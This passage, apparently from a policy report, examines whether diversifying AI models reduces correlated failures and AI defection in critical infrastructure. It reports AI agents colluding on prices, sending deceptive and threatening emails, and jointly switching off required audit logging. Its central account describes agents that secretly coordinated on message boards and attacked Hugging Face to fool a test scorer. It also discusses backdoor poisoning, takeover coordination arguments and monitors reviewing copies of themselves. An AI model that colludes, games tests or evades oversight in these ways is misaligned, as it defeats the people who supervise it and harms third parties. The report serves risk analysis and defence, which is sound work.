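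One person could therefore publish enough poisoned text to affect a model. If several developers collected the same documents, the same backdoor would be in all their models, much as the Log4j flaw was in many companies' software. The study did not test this, because the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. Real developers each filter what they collect in their own way, and later training might remove the backdoor. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it take a subtle harmful action.

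Poisoned data would affect only models trained on it. A model whose training data was collected before the poisoning would be unaffected, just as servers running older versions of OpenSSL were not vulnerable to Heartbleed. However, that model would usually be less capable than newer ones.

### What the number of vendors tells an owner

A second vendor protects against failures that begin inside one company, such as an outage, a faulty update or a decision to withdraw a product. This works only if the second vendor doesn't depend on the first, for instance by reselling its model. The number of vendors is a much weaker indicator of whether their models make the same mistakes.

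The most striking case in the data from Kim and colleagues involves a model from Google and one from a company called Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. As far as this test could show, an owner who bought both for diversity would have gotten almost the same errors from each.

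An owner could learn more from each model's lineage and training data sources, but commercial developers often don't publish these details. The owner can instead give the candidate models a few hundred cases from the actual job and count how often they fail together. This avoids the argument about difficulty, because joint failures on that job matter whatever causes them. The test also shows whether a less accurate but more unusual model would improve the vote.

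A test for shared errors covers only the kinds of cases it includes. Two models that rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary work could still have the same backdoor, because neither would show it until somebody used the trigger.

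## Evidence on whether different AI agents act together

A shared backdoor is still a passive failure, much like a flaw in an operating system. Unlike operating systems, AI agents might choose when to fail and agree to fail together. They can exchange messages, recognize a common interest, and behave well until they have a good chance of success.

If AI agents can persuade one another to defect, diversity has to prevent agreement as well as shared flaws. Take three models that decide by majority vote, each with an independent 0.10 chance of being disposed to defect. The chance that at least two have this disposition is 0.028, compared with 0.10 for three identical copies. But if a single defecting model has an independent 0.5 chance of persuading each of the others to join it, the chance of a defecting majority rises to 0.21, and identical copies would be safer. In this example, diversity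 stops helping once the chance of persuasion passes about 0.16.

### The dispute over coordination

People who work on AI safety disagree about how likely AI agents are to act together. Those who worry about it argue that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that trains a system with human-level skills could use the same computers to run perhaps hundreds of millions of copies. If that many copies worked together, they might overpower people without being any smarter than them. They could do honest work for years and act only once they had spread throughout the economy, to avoid isolated attacks that they would lose. Splitting the AIs among many companies and governments would not help if the AIs cooperated across those boundaries.

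This argument assumes that the AIs coordinate, so it shows how much damage coordination could do, but not how likely coordination is.

The opposing case is that a highly capable system need not have lasting aims of its own. An owner can give each system a narrow task with limited time and resources, and can set some systems to look for faults in the work of others. Experience with cartels also suggests that collusion is fragile. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews this experience. Collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, can punish anyone who cheats, and face weak outside monitoring. An owner could remove some of these conditions, for instance by changing which models work together and keeping them from recognizing one another.

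The standard reply is that very intelligent systems would find a way around such arrangements if they all did better by cooperating, even if their aims differed. Suppose two AIs want incompatible things, and each values being in control at 1 and any other outcome at 0. Each gets 0 if people stay in charge, but can expect 0.5 if the two take over together and toss a coin for control. They would have no reason to cooperate if each cared as much about stopping the other as about winning, but nobody knows how to train two models to have exactly opposite aims.

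The owner can make an offer too. If the takeover has a 40% chance of success, each AI expects only 0.2 from it, and would do better by exposing the plan for a reward it values at 0.3. Competition authorities already use this idea. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel it belonged to, according to Idowu and colleagues, who propose similar leniency for AI agents. For this to work, an AI has to want something the owner can give and believe the owner will keep the promise.

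Both sides depend on assumptions about what goals future systems will have. Even if those goals were known, an owner would still need to know how much harm a few defecting models could do among many honest ones.

### When mixing models raises the risk

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose an organization uses a large number of models. The chance of a catastrophe is then

risk = *p*·*c*·(1 − *ε*)<sup>*η*</sup> + (1 − *p*)·*c*·*ε*<sup>*η*</sup>

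Here *p* is the chance that the basic training process produces models disposed to defect, and *ε* is the chance that any one model turns out differently from the rest. If the basic process goes wrong, a fraction 1 − *ε* of the models will defect, and if it goes right, a fraction *ε* will. If *ε* = 0, all the models are alike.

The chance of catastrophe is *c* if every model defects and *c*·*x*<sup>*η*</sup> if only a fraction *x* of them do, so a high *η* means that a defecting minority is unlikely to cause one. The table uses *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, with *ε* = 0.2 for the mixed models. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

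| *η* | Danger if half the models defect | Risk with identical models | Risk with mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.537 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.109 |

With these inputs, mixing helps only if *η* is above about 1.6, and more mixing is not always better. With *η* = 3, the risk falls to 0.089 as *ε* increases to one third, then rises.

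Part of the increase in the upper rows comes from using worse models, not from diversity itself. Mixing in this example raises the average model's chance of defecting from 0.20 to 0.32. An owner who has to add less trustworthy models to get variety takes on this added risk. If each model's chance stayed at 0.20 (with *p* = 0.125 and *ε* = 0.1, for instance), the risk would be 0.20 with *η* = 1, exactly as for identical models, and 0.092 with *η* = 3.

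Whether diversity helps therefore depends mainly on *η*, which varies with the job and the safeguards around it. An honest minority of models could warn people about a plot, point out a backdoor in another model's code, or reveal abilities that the others hide in tests. If people would listen and had time to act, *η* would be high. But a single defecting model might leak secrets, corrupt later models' training data, or copy itself to an outside computer. For harms like these, *η* is low and the owner's situation is close to the one-breach arrangement, where diversity adds risk.

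Suppose an owner has one honest model and one defecting model, can't tell which is which, and the defecting model working alone would copy itself out 30% of the time. Picking one of the two at random gives a 15% risk. Using both guarantees that the defecting model is present, so using both is safer only if the honest model cuts the 30% risk by more than half. The honest model might do so by monitoring the other, but only if it notices the attempt.

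The formula counts defecting models but does not account for whether they cooperate. It would overstate the danger if defectors with incompatible aims exposed each other, and understate it if defectors recruited honest models. Finding out which is more likely requires watching different agents interact.

### Agents that set prices

Economists have studied whether AI agents act together when they are sellers that can profit by keeping prices high together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on DeepSeek-R1 sold competing products. Each agent set a price every round and then saw its own sales and profit, but was not told how customers would respond to a price. The researchers made some agents patient, by instructing them to seek profit over a long period, and others shortsighted.

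Patience matters because undercutting a rival brings one good round and then a price war. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price, 14 in the round when it undercuts, and 6 in every round after that. If a seller values each round's profit at *δ* times the profit of the round before, it prefers to keep the price high when

10 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 14 + 6*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which means when *δ* is at least 0.5. Both sellers have to pass this threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to undermine the arrangement. Keppo and colleagues found that the agents behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts.

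| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two shortsighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one shortsighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

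Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning agent could not interpret the language-model agent's signals of cooperation, and the pair never reached lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds. Two language models of different sizes still colluded. In a pairing of a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. They took longer to settle than two models of equal size, but their final price was almost as high.

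The number of sellers had a mixed effect on prices. Groups of five could not keep prices high, which fits the theory that large cartels are unstable, but groups of three charged more than groups of two.

These results are encouraging for diversity, but the study varied the models very little. In most of the pairs, the same model played both sellers, with different instructions or data. The 32B and 14B versions were both based on DeepSeek-R1, so their results are weak evidence about unrelated models. The Q-learning program, which differed most, can't read or write messages, so it is a poor stand-in for a second developer's language model.

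### Agents that write to each other

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied models from different developers in a shared simulated market. Thirteen models, usually four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses over 20 simulated years and could email one another. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception or collusion.

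Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About two thirds of these were false claims, and about a fifth, or less than 3% of all emails, were proposals to collude, including veiled ones. In one proposal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 invited Google's Gemini 3 Pro to charge the same prices, $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, even though the two models have different developers. Li and colleagues counted proposals whether or not the recipient accepted, so the figures don't measure how often collusion succeeded.

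Misconduct rates varied much more among versions of the same developer's models than between developers. The standard deviation averaged 10.04 percentage points among versions from the same developer, compared with 2.17 points among the developers' averages.

This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because averages always vary less than the individual figures behind them. If the developer made no difference, averages of four models each would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some models also sent very few emails (one sent only 21), which makes their rates unreliable and increases the apparent spread. There is no sign in the data that the developer matters, but three developers are too few to rule it out. An owner should test the particular version on offer and not rely on its developer's reputation.

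A model's rate of misconduct also can't show whether it misbehaves together with others. A more relevant test compares the emails a model sends to models from its own developer with those it sends to rivals' models. With the main classifier, the odds of misconduct were 1.12 times as high when both models came from the same developer (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.68). With a classifier built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, they were 1.71 times as high (1.15 to 2.55). Li and colleagues call the question unresolved. Even a clear result would mostly have concerned false claims, which may hurt the recipient instead of helping it.

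The clearest finding was that misconduct prompted more misconduct. The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent one. Agents showed no sign of saving misconduct for the end, when rivals would have less time to retaliate. The odds of a misaligned email instead fell by about 10% with every 30 simulated days.

Agents can also break a rule together without any of them proposing it. In Edoardo Chidichimo's study *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring a piece of software. A rule required audit logging to stay on, but the agents switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo traced which messages had supported these decisions. In 74% of the cases that qualified for analysis, the supporting messages included one from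 another agent.

When the agents decided again without the messages that had supported the violation, the violation rate dropped from 98% to 9%. But when several messages independently supported the violation, removing only the most important one left the rate at 93%. A monitor that looks for a ringleader, or for a single message that breaks a rule, could miss this kind of failure. Using different models would not necessarily prevent it either, since any model that accepts the reports as true may act on them.

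### The Hugging Face incident

A far larger case of agents working together began by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

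The agents had a common interest because many of their tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to fake success. They wrongly thought that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. A trick that fooled the scorer would help all of them, and one agent's success would not hurt the others.

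The agents soon organized themselves. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Others made rules for vetoing plans, and some later signed messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. Some agents sought out others that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would inform the group. Coordination sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

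More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Participation rose rapidly after one agent showed that the attack could work. The agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but according to METR, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A few held back. One refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another withdrew from a different group experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of benefiting and perhaps more than a 20% chance of failing its own task.

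The refusal shows that agents in similar circumstances do not always act alike. But almost all of these agents acted alike, and the few exceptions did not stop the attack. OpenAI says it discovered the attack on July 19, six days after it ended, when it detected suspicious internal activity. Its staff had noticed an earlier message board on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

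The agents in the attack ran two OpenAI models. About 95% ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI reports that the research model trained during a period when agents had access to an unintended message board. OpenAI also let agents delegate work and talk to each other in some of its training. The habit of seeking out and helping other agents could therefore have come from training, although METR did not investigate this.

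GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR received from agents on the main board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. Its agents therefore appear to have joined the attack roughly half as often as the research model's. However, the percentages are rounded, and a larger share of the Sol agents may have finished before the attack began.

Even a firm difference between these two models would not test the kind of diversity that matters to an owner choosing among vendors, because one company trained both and both faced the same test and the same impossible tasks. METR noticed that agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, and suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models. Agents from another developer might not have understood the messages, might have ignored them, or might have joined in just as readily.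 Other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's agents, but this doesn't show that agents from different companies would use one together.

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. This meant that Sol was reviewing copies of itself, a problem that using another developer's model would have avoided. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no specific instance of Sol lying but could not rule it out.

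### From price-fixing to defection

The pricing games and the Hugging Face incident support different conclusions because the agents had different incentives. Each seller can gain for a while by undercutting the others, so collusion tends to break down in a larger or more varied group. The agents on the message board had little to gain by betraying one another, and every newcomer brought more labor and ideas. Models that defected in a critical role could resemble either group. They might betray each other, as cartel members do, if their goals were incompatible, but a larger group might be stronger if their main goal was to escape the same oversight.

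Some of the differences that disrupted price-fixing would be hard to use against defection. Keppo and colleagues made an agent impatient by giving it instructions, but a model working against its owner may ignore such instructions and wait as long as necessary. An owner has more control over which data and which other agents a model can access, and unequal data did weaken collusion in the pricing games.

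In other ways, defection should be harder to coordinate than a price. The sellers had hundreds of rounds to learn from each other's responses, and a failed attempt cost them a little profit. Models planning a serious act of sabotage might get only one attempt, and inviting the wrong partner could expose them. The agents at OpenAI took few precautions against exposure and posted their plans where any agent that found the board could read them.

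Those agents also were not trying to harm OpenAI. They knowingly broke its rules to pass a test it had given them. METR also found that when the agents discussed altering their transcripts, they wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of a model will cooperate in misconduct they recognize as wrong. It is much weaker evidence about whether models with a lasting aim of their own would cooperate, which is the question in the argument over coordination.

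A more direct experiment would give agents from several developers a task on which they could cheat only by working together. Researchers could compare groups of agents from one lineage with mixed groups, and offer agents a reward for reporting a plan to cheat. This would show whether mixing models makes joint cheating less common. It would reveal less about a model waiting for a chance to do serious harm, because such a model would have good reason to behave well in the experiment.

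## AI in critical roles: how concentrated it is, and what diversifying it would take

An organization that wants to mix AI models first has to know which ones it already depends on, and there are few published figures on this. Some of the best come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Each firm listed its top three outside suppliers of cloud computing, models and data.

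| | Share of the three most-named suppliers, 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | somewhat above 73% | 73% |
| Models | 18% | 44% |
| Data | 25% | 33% |

These are shares of the suppliers that firms named, not of the work the suppliers do. If 100 firms each name three model suppliers, the three leading suppliers' 44% share is 132 of the 300 mentions. Those mentions could come from 44 firms that each named all three, or they could be spread so that all 100 firms use at least one. The survey therefore shows that the supply of models became more concentrated in two years, but not how many firms would be in trouble if one supplier failed.

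The stakes were also fairly low in 2024. Firms rated 16% of their uses of AI as highly important, and only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. But firms expected the median number of uses per firm to rise from 9 to 21 within three years. Outside suppliers already provided a third of uses, up from 17% in 2022.

For power, transport and communications, the evidence shows more about where AI use is heading than about how much there is. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the Internet, and note that utilities have struggled with attacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse a decision.

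### Different products, one model

Counting suppliers can miss dependence on AI models embedded in the products they sell. In the Bank of England's survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had made it. The firms also listed these hidden models among the risks they expected to grow most.

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration risk, where many organizations depend on one supplier, from correlation risk, where separate systems make similar mistakes because they rely on similar data or assumptions (Business Quarter, *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, 2026). Concentration shows up as an outage, but correlated mistakes may never appear as a single event. People may notice them only as a pattern of complaints, insurance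 claims and lawsuits at unconnected organizations, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026).

Zurich commissioned the report, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, and 36 of the 50 interviews it draws on were with Zurich's own executives. The report does not estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is best read as informed opinion from insurers, who would have to pay many related claims at once.

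A hypothetical electricity company shows how hidden dependence can arise. It buys a scheduling tool, a security monitor and a customer assistant, each from a different vendor. The scheduling tool uses a model called M directly through its developer. The security monitor also uses M, but through a cloud company. The customer assistant runs on the same cloud and uses a model that its vendor trained on M's outputs.

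| Event | Scheduling tool | Security monitor | Customer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer withdraws it | Stops | Stops | Keeps working |
| The cloud company has an outage | Keeps working | Stops | Stops |
| Somebody finds a way to manipulate M | At risk | At risk | Perhaps at risk |

The company has three contracts, but no two of its products are fully separate. To find this out, it would have to ask each vendor which model and cloud it uses and where the model came from.

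### Six things two systems can share

Ghanem gives a more complete list of questions to ask. He describes six dimensions along which two AI systems, such as one that writes software and one that checks it, can share a basis. He notes that switching vendors changes only the training procedure and part of the lineage.

| Dimension | What two systems might share | Does a second vendor change it? |
|---|---|---|
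| Training data | The same public code and manuals | Usually not |
| Lineage | A base model or a teacher model | Sometimes |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same safety training and tests | Yes, unless both vendors use similar methods |
| Tools and context | The same agent software, instructions and search sources | Only if the owner changes these too |
| Method of checking | Both judge by what they learned in training, not by calculation or proof | No |
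| Standard for the check | The same written specification | No |

The training data may matter most for software. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable. The rate varied only slightly between models, and they made broadly the same mistakes.

He also shows that a formal rule can fail to cover all this. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for independent verification, requires the organization that checks the work to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three requirements and still license the same model.

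Ghanem's list is about errors, so it leaves out some dependencies that matter for outages, such as electricity and legal permission to use a model.

### Testing a checker

Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether a checker is independent of the system it checks, which he calls the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = (share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses) / (share of independently seeded flaws that it misses)

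The seeded flaws come from a source other than the builder, such as engineers who plant mistakes on purpose. A ratio of 1 means the checker misses the builder's flaws no more often than the seeded ones. A higher ratio means the checker tends to miss what the builder gets wrong. This is another form of the covariance in the earlier models of shared failure.

Say the electricity company's model writes 1,000 work plans, of which 100 contain a flaw. Engineers deliberately add another 200 flaws, and the company tests three checkers on both sets of flaws.

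| Checker | Missed, of the builder's 100 flaws | Missed, of the 200 seeded flaws | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the builder | 30 | 20 (10%) | 3 |
| An unrelated, weaker model | 20 | 40 (20%) | 1 |
| An unrelated, much weaker model | 40 | 80 (40%) | 1 |

The company should choose the checker that misses the fewest of the builder's flaws. Here that is the weaker unrelated model, which lets through 20 of 100. The copy lets through 30, although the company would expect only 10 from its results on the seeded flaws, which were the best of any checker. The ratio alone can't identify the best checker, because the much weaker model also has a ratio of 1 and lets through 40. The ratio does help explain why a checker does badly, and it helps the company judge whether to trust a test that used only seeded flaws.

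A high ratio can also arise because the builder's mistakes are subtler than the ones the engineers planted, so any checker would miss more of them. The company can test this by checking whether unrelated models also miss more of the builder's mistakes. In this example, they miss both kinds equally often, so subtlety is unlikely to explain the copy's ratio of 3. The counts are also small enough for chance to affect that ratio, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 5.0.

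Ghanem's central claim is that models with a shared basis fail together when they build, defend and test software. He calls this a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across all three roles. His ratio would be a reasonable way to test whether models make mistakes together, but it would reveal much less about whether they deliberately defect together, because a model that would later approve a harmful plan can still catch every seeded flaw now.

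### Whether safety training fails together

Two unrelated models might still both be disposed to defect if the methods meant to prevent it fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as people intend) against seven conditions that might make them fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces most of the human raters with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

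Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance too far or too suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, produces bad behavior in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- What a model learned in safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

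The two techniques that use AI supervisors could also fail if the AI systems colluded. A second vendor using the same techniques may therefore add little protection under any of these conditions.

Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which Dung and Mai think could expose a model that pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering is a way to find and adjust concepts such as honesty inside a model, and it could work even if AI systems collude. In Dung and Mai's table, only the last of the five conditions clearly causes both techniques to fail. But nobody has shown that debate can be built into a leading model, or that the two techniques work together.

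These are the authors' judgments, not experimental results, and the paper is not always consistent. Its table lists no deception or collusion problems for one technique, iterated amplification, but according to the text both are possible. The broad pattern therefore deserves more weight than any single entry.

Having a failure condition in common also does not mean that two techniques always fail together. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases, and if their failures coincide perfectly, once in 10. In between, there might be a 20% chance that a dangerous condition arises, and under that condition each technique might independently have a 50% chance of failing. Each technique would still fail 10% of the time, but all ten would fail together with a probability of

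0.2 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0002

or about once in 5,000 cases. Layers that share a weakness can still be worth having, but they fall far short of what independence would promise.

### A utility with three AI roles

Suppose the invented electricity company gives AI three roles. A planner proposes which switches to open and close, an approver accepts or rejects each proposal, and a restorer brings the power back after a blackout.

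DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The table below shows how much this principle helps if each model has a 5% chance of being disposed to defect. It assumes that an honest approver catches every harmful action and that defecting models help each other. In the last column, each model's total chance is still 5%, but this includes a 1% chance that a shared cause, such as poisoned training data, makes every model defect.

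| Arrangement | Chance that a harmful action goes through, if models are independent | With a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One model in all three roles | 5% | 5% |
| Three models, restorer acts without approval | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Three models, approver also checks the restorer | 0.49% | 1.3% |
| One model plans and restores, another approves both | 0.25% | 1.2% |

Buying three models does not reduce the risk as long as the restorer can act alone. Once the approver checks everything, two models are slightly safer than three, because a third adds another chance that a bad model will be able to propose harmful actions. Having an approver that differs from whatever it checks matters more than the number of models. Even then, a cause of failure shared by the models sets a minimum risk that no arrangement of them can reduce.

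The assumption about honest approvers is optimistic. If the approver misses 10% of harmful proposals, a planner that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The company therefore has to investigate the first suspicious proposal, not just reject it.

The three roles also need different kinds of help. A bad planner can cause harm by leaving out an operation the network needs, because an approver who sees only proposals won't notice what is missing. A second model that plans from the same data might expose the omission. A conventional power-flow program can calculate the currents each plan would produce and reject any plan that overloads a line. Ghanem regards such tools as independent of AI models for the faults they cover, but sees their limited coverage as a weakness. For example, the program would accept a plan that cuts off a clinic missing from the company's records,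 though an engineer who knows the district might object. All of these checks still depend on the same network map and meter readings.

A bad approver can't start a harmful action alone, but it can block every useful one, which could be just as damaging in a storm. Requiring a second approver to agree makes blocking easier, since either one can reject a plan. It may be better to let an engineer overrule a rejection, as long as the plan passes the power-flow program's safety check.

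A person in this role is not necessarily independent of the model. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think it was secure. He recommends having reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the model's, which other research found reduces over-reliance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that in one database of AI incidents, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This is weak evidence that oversight prevents harm, because the unsupervised systems may have been doing more dangerous work.

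Some decisions also have to be made faster than a person can review them. For these, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions a model may take alone, and include only those that the organization can undo in time. Disconnecting an overloaded power line might qualify, because operators can reconnect it, but sending current through a line that a crew is repairing would not.

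The restorer is the hardest role to diversify. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so it depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. If the restorer runs in a data center that has lost its power or its connection, a second model in the same place will be unavailable too. A restart procedure stored at the company needs no outside connection, but it may not suit the damage. Crews can also put physical locks on switches so that no model can operate them. But the crews have to practice, and Ghanem cites an old finding that more reliable automation gives people less practice at taking over.

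### When a model becomes unavailable

In 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to DeBardeleben, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. After the government lifted the restriction, Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organizations.

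A company that used Fable 5 as its planner and Mythos 5 as its approver would have lost both at once. Another American developer's model would have kept working unless the government's order also covered it. A company outside the United States that wanted protection against such orders would need a model from another country, or one it could run on its own computers.

Everybody notices such a loss immediately, and any adequate replacement solves the problem. A defecting model, by contrast, keeps working normally until it acts, so its owner does not know that it needs replacing.

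A spare model makes a complete loss of supply much less likely, provided the two suppliers fail for unrelated reasons, but it also adds another model that might be disposed to defect. The company can avoid most of this extra risk by giving the spare no access to live systems until it is needed. The company would still have to test the spare regularly with its own tools and procedures, or the spare may not work when the main model becomes unavailable.

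### What diversity costs

The most direct drawback of diversifying is that the best second model is often less capable than the first, as the company found with its checkers. A weaker approver can be worth using if it catches different mistakes, but a weaker restorer may simply take longer to bring the power back.

Each model also needs passwords, permissions and connections to company systems, all of which give attackers more ways in. Security staff have to understand how every model responds to malicious instructions hidden in a document or an email.

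The amount of testing grows faster than the number of models. Ghanem advises measuring independence again whenever a model is updated. A company with two models that each change four times a year would have to repeat its one comparison eight times a year. With five models, each update affects four pairs, so the company would need 80 comparisons a year. It could reduce this number by comparing only the models that check each other.

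Repairs can also take longer. If a plan passes through three vendors' models before it causes an outage, engineers have to work out which model made the mistake, and each vendor may blame another. With a single model, they would need only one investigation and one correction.

Models also behave differently in the same situation. One might disconnect a neighborhood early in a storm to protect equipment, while another might do so later. Customers would have reason to complain if their service depended on which model was running, and operators would find it harder to notice when something was wrong.

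Diversity in safety training is even harder to buy. Scientist AI, one of the more distinctive proposals that Dung and Mai examine, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, but an electricity company cannot choose such a system until somebody builds it. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would put off commercial developers, so they suggest public funding.

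### Many suppliers or a few

The case for relying on a variety of AI developers and models is strongest for society as a whole. If utilities, banks and hospitals depend on different developers' models, one developer's mistake can't stop all of them, and no developer or model controls so much that others can't resist it. Customers can also leave a supplier that behaves badly. Insurers need companies' losses to be somewhat independent, because they can pay for one company's loss from other companies' premiums only if most companies don't suffer the same loss at once.

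One argument for having fewer, better-secured systems is that there are not enough skilled people to examine dozens of models thoroughly. Models from a few closely inspected developers might each be less likely to defect than models from many lightly inspected ones. This advantage matters most where one bad model could cause a disaster, because much of the risk then comes from the least careful developer.

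Which of these arguments is stronger depends partly on whether a country can withstand the failure of one utility. Suppose ten utilities replace one shared model with ten independent ones, and each model again has a 5% chance of defecting. The chance that all ten utilities are compromised falls from 5% to almost zero, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5% to 40%. The change is worthwhile if neighboring utilities can keep the power on, but harmful if a single compromised utility can bring down the whole grid.

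Better inspection could change the result. If a country concentrated its experts on one model and cut that model's chance of defection from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of any utility being compromised would also fall to 0.5%. But nobody can yet measure a model's chance of defection, so nobody could verify the improvement. If the experts were wrong about that model, all ten utilities would be exposed.

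Each utility could use one well-tested model for most of its work and a different one as the approver. If its neighbors chose other models, there would be variety across the country without any utility needing many models. But a utility can't tell whether its neighbors have chosen the same models. A regulator could find out by requiring every utility to report the model, its lineage and the cloud service behind each critical role.
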